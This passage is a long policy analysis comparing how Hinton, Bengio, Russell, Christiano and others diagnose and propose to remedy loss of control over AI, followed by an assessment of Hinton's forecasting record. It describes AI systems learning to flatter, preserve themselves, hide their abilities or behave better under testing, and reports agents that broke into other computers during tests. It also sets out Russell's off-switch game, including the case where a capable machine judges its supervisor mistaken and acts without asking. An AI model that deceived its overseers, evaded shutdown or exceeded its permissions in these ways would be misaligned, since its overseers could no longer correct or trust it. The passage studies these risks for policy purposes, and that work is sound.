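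With these safeguards, there is a better case for letting Bengio keep both roles than for making him choose. Without them, officials have to rely on his fairness, which those who already distrust the campaign have little reason to do. Haas's test for an epistemic community would be a good check on him. If better containment stopped the break-ins for several years and Bengio were fair, he would publish that finding prominently as chair and then campaign for looser limits.

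## Shared alarm, different remedies

As chair of two official reports, Bengio leaves the choice of policy to governments, but he proposes several policies as a campaigner. The other scientists who fear losing control of AI also propose several, but they do not all want the same ones. The table is based on each scientist's most recent detailed statements.

| Who | Statement | Source of the danger | Remedy |
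|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Interview, 6 October 2026; lecture, November 2026 | Rewards teach AI to pass tests, and people cannot supervise something far cleverer than themselves | Proof of safety before release, more safety research, AI that cares about people |
| Bengio | Security Council speech, 23 September 2026 | Training gives agents goals nobody chose, and companies race to make them stronger | Licences, liability insurance, incident reports, international agreements, "Scientist AI" |
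| Russell | Senate testimony, July 2023; Shanghai joint statement, July 2025 | Machines pursue objectives that people have specified badly | Prohibited behaviours, demonstrable safety, machines that are unsure what people want |
| Yao and other Chinese signers | Shanghai joint statement, July 2025 | AI systems deceive their creators and undermine control | Mandatory testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, a coordinating body |
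| Paul Christiano | Personal statement, 9 September 2026 | AI may soon automate AI research before anyone has solved alignment | Slower development where necessary, shared evidence and standards, coordination between states |
| Signers of the superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Companies are racing towards something nobody knows how to control | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |

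### Why they expect AI to misbehave

The scientists agree most closely on what goes wrong in training. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post of 11 September 2026, Bengio explains the problem in two steps. Companies first train a model to imitate text written by people pursuing their own aims, so the model learns patterns of behaviour directed at the same aims. The companies then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers, completing tasks with software tools, and replies that human raters approve of. After this training, the model behaves as if it were still being rewarded.

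Bengio thinks this explains much of the bad behaviour. Raters often prefer to hear what they already believe, so models learn to flatter. Instrumental convergence may lead a system to preserve itself even though nobody asked it to. Larger models with more training are better at finding ways to reach their goals, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to get worse unless companies change how they train models.

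Hinton's account is similar. Huxiu reports his worry that rewards may teach a clever system to pass an evaluation rather than to behave well. He repeated the point at a lecture in Toronto in November, which Shivaune Field covered for Forbes Australia in *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). Christiano, who spoke at the same event, helped to develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, so he was criticising his own work too.

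Christiano is more worried than most about speed. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he notes OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He thinks this could set off an intelligence explosion, and that within six months of full automation, algorithms could advance more than they have in the decade or so since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hinton and Bengio also take the possibility of such an explosion seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which they co-wrote with Chan, Winter and colleagues.

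He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that the figures only express how big he thinks the problem is. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he expects the danger to grow. In Toronto two months later, he spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He may have raised his estimate or may consider 15% high.

Russell's diagnosis is older and does not depend on language models. In written testimony to the Senate, Russell (2023) defined learning machines as ones that get better at achieving their objectives through experience. His first example was Arthur Samuel's 1956 draughts program, which learned to beat its creator. In *Human Compatible*, he argued that the objective is the problem, because engineers cannot write down everything people care about and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they leave out.

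### Caring, uncertain or without goals

From these similar diagnoses, Hinton, Russell and Bengio have arrived at three different ideas of what a safe machine would be like.

Hinton doubts that people could control a much more intelligent system by force. In Toronto he compared it to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult. He told his October interviewer that an off switch would not be enough, because a system might hide its abilities or behave better in tests than in use. He therefore wants developers to make AI care about people. In 2025 he compared this to a mother's instinct to care for her baby, which lets the baby get its way with someone far more capable. He is much less clear about how to make a machine care. One of his suggestions is to train a model first on the conduct people want and show it the world's lying and violence later, instead of training it on everything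 at once and trying to correct the result.

Russell wants a machine that serves people but remains unsure what they want. He and his colleagues at Berkeley have expressed the idea as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action, and it does not know the action's value to the person, U. If it acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average of the possible values. If it switches itself off, it gets zero. If it asks first, and the person allows the action only when U is above zero, it can expect

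E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and asking a person who always answers correctly is worth 7. A robot that was certain its action was good would gain nothing by asking, which is why Russell wants machines to stay uncertain. But if the person gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth only 3, and the robot does better by acting at once. Hinton's five-year-old is therefore a problem for Russell's design too, because a very clever machine may conclude that its supervisor is usually wrong.

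Bengio would leave the goals out. His Scientist AI, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it, would form hypotheses about the world, use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true, and do nothing else. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how it would work and why they think it would be safe. It has three stages:

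1. Software sorts the training data. It records most sentences as claims that somebody made, with the source and date, and reserves the form of plain fact for such things as direct measurements, proved statements and hypotheses to be tested. "The company says its model is safe" becomes evidence about what the company says, while the model's safety remains an open question.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all this evidence. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from some prior beliefs and updating them on the data. Developers never reward it for what happens after people use its answers.
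3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the chance of a specified harm if it answers with the chance if it stays silent.

The guardrail compares the two chances as log-odds. If p is the chance of harm after an answer and q the chance after silence, the system withholds the answer when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. If p were 1% and q were 0.1%, to invent an example, the difference would be about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would say nothing, even though a 1% chance of harm may sound small.

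To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and his colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors would do this, and that training offers no reward for finding one. They prove that, if their assumptions hold, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor.

The proof depends heavily on those assumptions. The team specifies what the sorting software must achieve but provides no finished method for achieving it. The proof does not cover errors caused by a lack of data, people who use an honest Predictor to do harm, or an agent that a company could build around the Predictor. The 2025 proposal had already acknowledged that a Scientist AI might acquire goals by accident or because someone modified it. So the design cannot replace regulation. Bengio seems to accept this,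 since he asked the Security Council both for AI that is safe by design and for international agreements to guarantee it.

Hinton's caring machine would have a powerful goal of its own, which is what Bengio most wants to avoid. If developers got the caring slightly wrong, a very capable agent would pursue the wrong goal. But Bengio's alternative, a system that only answers questions, is less useful to customers who want work done, and building it would not stop anyone else from building agents. Bengio told the Council he was confident that people can create AI that demonstrably remains under their control. Hinton admitted in Toronto that nobody knows how to ensure this for superintelligence. Ministers have a reason to fund safer designs and then require them if they believe Bengio, and a stronger reason to slow AI development if they believe Hinton.

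### Proof of safety before release or before training

Hinton's main legal proposal, modelled on drug approval, would require developers to submit safety evidence for independent assessment before releasing a model. At present, they release a model first and fix faults as they appear.

Approval at release would have come too late to prevent the accidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. Hinton recognizes this difficulty. He told the interviewer that a model sitting in a file does nothing, and that the danger begins when a company runs it to test it. His comparison with medicines is weak here because a pill cannot leave a laboratory on its own. Bengio's version handles the problem better because developers would have to prove safety before training as well as before deployment.

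Russell starts with rules about behaviour, such as his proposal that operators must shut down any system that breaks into other computers. Such a rule is fairly easy to write because an investigator can establish whether a system broke into a computer without determining its goals. But it works only if the operator can still shut the system down after the break-in. Developers of the most capable systems would therefore also have to show in advance that the forbidden behaviour will not occur, a requirement that brings Russell's programme close to Bengio's licence.

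None of this settles what an official should do if nobody can supply the proof. Bengio says the companies have no convincing technical solution. If he is right, an honest regulator would have to refuse a licence for the most dangerous systems, and licensing would amount to a ban until somebody found a solution. The signers of the superintelligence statement asked for roughly that. Russell, who signed it, said at the time that the proposal was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the statement, also wants an "FDA for AI", according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026).

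The gap between Hinton's steering wheel and a prohibition therefore depends largely on how strict the regulator is. A lenient regulator would approve almost everything companies submitted, while a strict one might approve no frontier model for years. Campaigners can all support "proof of safety" while expecting quite different results. Companies would fight hardest over the standard of proof, on which the scientists have given legislators the least help.

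Liability would put pressure on developers without requiring a regulator to judge each model. Bengio wants compulsory insurance, as in other dangerous industries. Insurers would charge careless companies more because they would expect to pay for their accidents. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) summarized a model bill on strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if no one can show that it was careless. Victims could sue, individually or as a group, for up to six years after discovering the injury, and state attorneys general could seek penalties. Universities, and businesses that merely use a frontier model, would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost onto either group.

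Liability would work best for harms on the scale of a hacked company or a damaged hospital. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction. Liability can still reduce the risk of a disaster if the same carelessness causes small accidents first, as the events of 2026 suggest it might.

### Whether anyone can stop

Hinton does not believe AI development will stop. He said in his October interview that if some companies and countries slowed down, others would carry on. Still, he gave Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development an A, and an A+ for the courage to make it in public. He added that large AI companies usually favour sensible regulation until somebody writes down a specific rule.

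Bengio, as he made clear to the Council, is less willing to accept the race as inevitable. Christiano thinks a single developer can do a good deal. He wants companies to improve their safeguards, slow down as much as that requires, and share evidence about the risks, which he thinks would prepare the way for coordination between states. Sizov (2026), writing for a Ukrainian technology site in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee Christiano joined has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. He may therefore be able to block a release, which Hinton and Bengio cannot do. But the committee has no power over Google or a laboratory in Beijing, and Christiano asks the public to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify.

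Those who want superintelligence prohibited are asking for a halt to only one line of work, while medical AI and today's chatbots could continue. This makes a halt easier to imagine than Hinton's general remarks suggest. But it is hard to know where the prohibited work begins, especially if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed any such ban in a debate with Tegmark on Shapira's podcast. Even a sympathetic official would have to ask how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe without studying something close to it. Bengio would presumably answer with a proof about the training method, but his proof so far covers one component, under assumptions that others have yet to test.

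### Companies, states and open models

The scientists also disagree about whom to restrain, although they seldom present this as a disagreement. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) counts the concentration of power among strong actors, states as well as companies, as a separate catastrophic risk. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he worried that firms could use AI to build monopolies and that politicians could use it to entrench themselves against opponents. His appeal to the Council therefore covered both countries and companies.

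This complicates his own remedy, because a licence gives a government power over who may build the strongest AI, and a treaty depends on the same governments to enforce it. His demands for independent experts and a global dialogue fit this concern better, since they would leave less of the decision to any one state. Hinton worries more about the profit motive, and hopes governments can make it profitable for companies to do what is good for society. The joint statements from Beijing and Shanghai treat states mainly as partners in enforcing the red lines. Chinese participants would have found it hard to present their own government as a danger, and a statement that did so would not have persuaded Chinese officials.

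Open models raise the same question. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone run and alter the model. Hinton has likened publishing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. He also pointed out in October that developers can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one, so the abilities of a company's most advanced model may spread even if the company keeps its weights private. Bengio's licence would presumably allow open release only if independent experts thought it safe to let anyone modify the model.

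The case for open models rests on a fear of concentrated power that Bengio shares, so he has to take it seriously. In *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, Bojić (2025) analysed two long interviews with each of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and rated Hinton and Bengio "high" for their emphasis on both existential danger and regulation. LeCun warned that a few proprietary models might come to control what people read and hear, and preferred many open ones. Open models also complicate the joint statements with China, because Zhipu AI, whose chief executive signed in Beijing, publishes the weights of many of its models. A red line against helping people build weapons is hard to enforce once thousands of strangers have copies of a model and can remove its safeguards.

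### What an official could adopt

These differences affect the scientists' authority. Members of an epistemic community, as Haas defines it, share a policy enterprise as well as beliefs about causes. Hinton, Bengio and Christiano largely agree about causes, but whether they share a policy enterprise depends on how much agreement the term requires. They need not agree on the details of a bill, so a shared aim of making developers show that frontier AI is safe might be enough. It would be harder to include someone who wanted only a ban, or someone who thought that improving practice inside the companies was enough. Scientists who agree on the problem can warn a government about it, but if each proposes a different law, the government can fairly doubt that any of those laws follows from the diagnosis.

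The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was blunter in an interview with Axios published on 3 October 2026: "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). His remark matters more than most because there was speculation that he would become the administration's AI czar, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). He was answering company chiefs such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Bill Gates, who had warned of a billion deaths. When Axios asked about executives who wanted regulation, he said they should then slow down.

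The complaint is wrong about the scientists. Ten days earlier Bengio had given the Security Council a list of measures, and the Future of Life Institute had published its model bill in July. The administration's policy also doesn't seem to result from a shortage of proposals. Sina Finance, a Chinese news service, reported that Trump had rejected new federal rules that same week at a meeting with technology executives. An administration that does not want new rules would probably reject even a proposal that all the scientists supported. Disagreement among the scientists does more damage with undecided legislators, who might vote for a law but cannot tell which one the experts want.

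Bessent is also closer to Bengio than his tone suggests. In September he said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted and that the government would not shield them from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Bengio told the Council the same about slowing down, and compulsory insurance assumes that companies remain liable. The two men disagree about whether liability is enough without a regulator.

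The scientists' best reply to Bessent is that most of their programmes include independent testing, incident reporting and an international body, but the wording of the recent texts only partly supports this.

| Text | Independent testing | Incident reporting | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing | Not a main demand | Yes, to coordinate standards |
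| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | No | No |
| Christiano, 9 September 2026 | Results that outsiders can verify | Sharing evidence about risk | Coordination, but no body named |
| Bengio's speech, 23 September 2026 | Yes, before training and before deployment | Yes, with a common definition | Agreements and dialogue, but no body named |
| Hinton's interview, 6 October 2026 | Yes, before release | Not a main demand | Not a main demand |
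| Containment letter, 13 October 2026 | Safe containment during tests | Yes | Yes, to standardise containment and record failures |

Hinton and Bengio support all three, but only when the letter they both signed and their individual statements are taken together. The Shanghai signers ask for two of the three. Christiano's statement is compatible with them but much vaguer. The superintelligence statement contains none of them, although a government could hardly enforce a ban without inspecting laboratories. The scientists also propose several jobs for the international body, including keeping a register of models, coordinating standards and recording failures. One organisation could do all of this, but nobody has said who would run it.

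"Independent testing" can also mean different things. Sina Finance reported that Trump supported outside evaluators in his voluntary accord with the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets developers decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Hinton and Bengio want an examiner who can refuse permission. Legislators told that everyone favours independent testing should ask what happens to a model that fails.

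Incident reporting is the demand that governments could meet soonest, and some already have. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the obligation has important gaps and that companies may leave incidents unreported. Bengio requested a common definition of an incident, which would help close these gaps. The Trump administration plans to propose a system for warning China of serious AI incidents, according to Stan, although Trump has said he does not want a safety agreement with Beijing.

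In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) calls for some steps at once, including independent reviewers embedded in the companies. She would leave the choice among the remaining proposals to a bipartisan commission of Congress, with members from inside and outside government, and cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A commission could make the scientists defend their remedies against one another and against lawyers and diplomats. But the 9/11 Commission took about twenty months to report, and Hinton thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare.

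## Past predictions as a reason to discount warnings

Hinton and Bengio want governments to act on their predictions, so their opponents have examined how earlier ones turned out. On his New York Times podcast in September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." He called the estimate "not grounded on science" and said the track record of people who predict doom was "literally horrible" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

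Hinton answered in an interview with the Guardian on 13 October. According to Constantin, Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. He also defended his foresight, saying that the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction not long ago, but "it's all happened".

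Hinton had already admitted something close to Huang's complaint about the 10%. In August he told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate a probability. His bus comparison illustrates how to respond to a 10% risk, but it gives no reason to believe the figure, since nobody can count AI catastrophes the way a transport authority counts crashes.

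Huang is wrong to say "all", however. Hinton expected neural networks to work when most of his colleagues did not, and Nvidia owes much of its fortune to their success. Huang also makes forecasts himself. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A few weeks earlier, he had advised AI laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control. His forecast of zero is more confident than Hinton's claim because it leaves no room for error.

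### What Hinton said about radiologists

Critics most often quote a prediction that Hinton made in 2016, when he told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes a fuller version, in which he allowed that it might take ten.

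The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling. Bengio and Richard Sutton were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on how hospitals work.

The advice was bad, because American hospitals have a shortage of radiologists and the number in practice has grown slowly. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that Yale researchers counted 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%. The number per 100,000 people hardly changed, going from 11.1 to 11.5. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported that a separate count, of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients, rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

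Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa). Consumer prices rose by about a third in those ten years, so much of the increase was inflation, but growing demand and rising real pay are not signs of a dying profession.

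Some students seem to have taken Hinton's advice. A young doctor wrote in The New Republic that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. The effect on the profession was probably small, since the Yale team found that the number of training places rose by a third between 2010 and 2025. Still, a confident but wrong warning can do harm if people act on it. Huang makes the same complaint about talk of doom, which he thinks could discourage young people from going to college.

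### What AI now does with scans

Hinton was much closer to the truth about the technology. By the end of 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. As early as 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most of these products look for one problem in one kind of image, and Mousa reports that their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital.

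The best evidence from routine care comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, in which two radiologists read every scan. They caught 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8%, without an increase in false alarms, and the reading workload fell by 44%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans. The study found that using AI to select the scans that need a radiologist's attention might cut human reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

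General-purpose models lagged behind specialised ones until recently. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), qualified radiologists did better than GPT-5 and four other leading models on 50 difficult cases, and did so on every type of scan. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so this result counts against Hinton's five-year date more than his ten-year one. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* calculated that the ten years ran out in November 2026. AI now matches or beats radiologists at some kinds of reading, but nobody has shown that it does so across all the scans they read.

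More accurate software alone would not have put radiologists out of work. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes on its own. The European Union, however, has cleared at least one tool that reads chest X-rays autonomously, Medical Brief reports.

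Critics cite radiology to show that AI changes the world more slowly than its inventors expect. But part of the delay in radiology came from regulators who demanded proof of safety and insurers who declined to bear the risk. Hinton and Bengio want similar restraints on frontier AI, and a company testing a new agent on its own computers has faced few of them. Radiology is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid job losses in regulated professions, but a weaker reason to doubt that an agent could escape from a laboratory.

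### How Hinton corrected himself

Hinton admitted the mistake to the New York Times in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together.

Hinton went further in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, published as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). One reason he gave for his mistake was that people use much more health care when it gets cheaper. If AI lowers the cost of reading a scan, doctors order more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans. Hinton concluded that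 he had been "way early" because he did not understand enough.

The correction is fairly complete and supports Gans's distinction. Hinton understood neural networks well but knew little about hospitals, and his conclusion required knowledge of both. His estimate of the risk of extinction also goes beyond what he knows about networks. He still believes that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, but he no longer gives a date, so this forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

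### Forecasts since the 1950s

Critics of the campaign can also point to much older failed predictions. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true only after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

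These were forecasts of success, and the men who made them mostly believed in programming computers with symbols and rules rather than in neural networks. Minsky was also a prominent sceptic about neural networks. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks cannot learn certain patterns, and they guessed that adding layers would not help much. Hinton spent decades showing that it did. It is therefore a little unfair to hold Minsky's failures against Hinton, although they do show that brilliant AI researchers can be very wrong about AI.

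In a more recent case, OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then led research, announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full version, warning that people could use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had said at the outset that it was unsure whether withholding the model was the right decision, and it had not forecast a disaster. People who distrust AI companies still cite the episode as a false alarm, but a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. The episode did make later, better-founded warnings from the people involved easier to dismiss as publicity.

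Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. He said this would be true even of a "GPT-5000". ChatGPT, released that November, could answer questions of this kind.

LeCun has also argued mathematically that models which write one word at a time must go wrong in long answers. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

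(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1% per word, the chance that a 1,000-word answer is entirely correct is about 0.004%, which implies that long answers should almost never be right. But models now routinely write long computer programs that work. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, whereas newer models check and correct their work. LeCun underestimated what these models could do, though he may still be right that a different design would understand the physical world better.

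Some forecasts have proved about right. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster technological progress, wrote in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess players by around the end of the century, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Other developments came sooner than specialists expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in less than two. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, but a Google model scored 50% in June 2022.

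Hinton's errors go both ways. His prediction about radiologists was too early, but when he left Google in 2023 he said he had previously thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio told the Senate much the same about himself. If the two have a consistent bias, it seems to be expecting hospitals to change too fast and the technology too slowly, rather than simply expecting too much of AI. A handful of remembered cases cannot establish that pattern, but they do contradict Huang's simpler story.

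### What quiet years can prove

Hinton's forecast about radiologists had a deadline, so anyone could see when it had failed. His estimate of the risk of extinction is harder to check because it is a probability. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance of happening thinks it probably won't happen, so its absence would not show that the estimate was wrong.

A simple calculation shows how little a few uneventful years can settle. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, spread evenly over the next 30 years. The chance in any three of those years is then 1%, so three years without a catastrophe are 99% likely. If there is no risk at all, they are certain. Now take someone who cannot decide between the two views and gives each a probability of 50%. After three quiet years, the probability they should give to the 10% view is

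(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.497.

Their belief falls from 50% to 49.7%. The table shows the same calculation for other claims, each starting with belief split evenly between the claim and the view that there is no risk.

| Claim | Years without a catastrophe | How likely such years are if the claim is right | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 30 years | 3 | 99% | 49.7% |
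| 10% over 30 years | 30 | 90% | 47.4% |
| 15% over 3 years | 3 | 85% | 45.9% |
| 90% over 3 years | 3 | 10% | 9.1% |

Paul Christiano's estimate in September 2026 was 15% over three years. Years without a disaster would count against it sooner than against Hinton's, though still not by much. Only someone who is nearly sure of an early disaster, as in the last row, loses most of their credibility if it doesn't happen.

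The same arithmetic applies to Huang's forecast. If Hinton's 10% were correct and spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of no catastrophe between September 2026 and the end of 2030 would still be nearly 99%. If none occurred, Huang would appear to have been right, but Hinton's estimate would be almost as plausible as before.

The space shuttle shows how misleading a run of successes can be. Before Challenger broke apart in 1986, shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so those flights were poor evidence for the managers' estimate. The programme lost two shuttles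 in 135 flights before it ended in 2011, a rate of about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

That comparison also exposes a weakness in Hinton's position. Shuttles flew often enough for people to learn whose estimate was better, but human extinction can happen only once, and no one would be alive afterward to check the forecast.

### What critics can fairly say

The arithmetic used to defend Hinton from Huang's attack can therefore also be used against him. If even thirty quiet years would lower belief in his claim only from 50% to 47.4%, the fact that it hasn't been refuted so far is no evidence for it. One could defend an invented danger in the same way. People who make a claim that experience can hardly refute have to support it in some other way.

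According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that a coming "singularity", in which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, was more certain than the technical process that would bring it about. He thought it unimportant that nobody could yet predict that process. Futurists who argue this way do not say what would change their minds.

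Hinton and Bengio do better than this, because researchers can test parts of the mechanism they describe, in which training gives a system unintended goals. If researchers kept looking for such goals in increasingly capable models and found none, the warnings would be less credible, however many years had passed. The break-ins of July 2026 are some evidence for the warnings, because they were more likely if Hinton is right than if Huang is. How strong that evidence is depends on whether LeCun is right that poor security explains the break-ins. Hinton's claim that "it's all happened" is an overstatement either way. Agents have communicated and attacked other computers without instructions, but they have not taken over anything that people could not take back.

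Critics can also point to overconfidence. Simon, Minsky and Hinton each expected AI to reach some milestone sooner than it did, and Hinton called his forecast about radiologists "completely obvious". When a person's mistakes are mostly in the same direction, listeners should adjust for it, so it would be reasonable to add some years to any date Hinton gives for the effects of AI on employment.

It is less clear how to adjust Hinton's 10% to 20%. If he tends to overestimate how fast AI will change the world, the figure should come down. If he tends to be overconfident, it may need to go up, because overconfident people give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. By that standard, Huang's 0% needs more correction than Hinton's 10%. The radiology case is a single forecast, remembered because it failed, so it cannot show which fault Hinton has. The commenter who worked out its deadline wrote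 that it was the only prediction by Hinton they knew of.

### What a fair record would contain

To judge Hinton by his record, someone would have to collect all his forecasts, including forgotten ones, and do the same for LeCun and Huang. Each forecast would need a date, a probability and a description of the event clear enough for both sides to agree whether it happened. Otherwise, people will count only the successes or failures that fit their opinion of the forecaster.

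Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 1. In February 2022 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their disagreement about how likely an AI system was to reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. Taking the two figures as exact, Christiano scores (0.08 − 1)², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky scores (0.16 − 1)², or about 0.71.

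Yudkowsky did better, although both thought the event unlikely, and one question is weak evidence of either man's general judgement. A useful record would need dozens of questions. Someone who makes twenty forecasts at 90% probability should be wrong on about two of them, so an observer who hears of only one cannot tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Even a long record would be imperfect evidence about extinction, because someone who is good at predicting exam scores may not be good at predicting whether people will lose control of AI. But it would show whether a forecaster tends to expect too much too soon, which is the fault Huang alleges.

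The public statements of Hinton, LeCun and Huang contain few forecasts that meet these conditions. "Never" has no date, and "in the end" has neither a date nor a probability. In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton forecast that AI would replace call-centre workers and read nearly all scans. He could add a year and a probability to each forecast without retracting anything, and people could then check both long before they could know whether he was right about extinction.

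## Measured effects on opinion and policy

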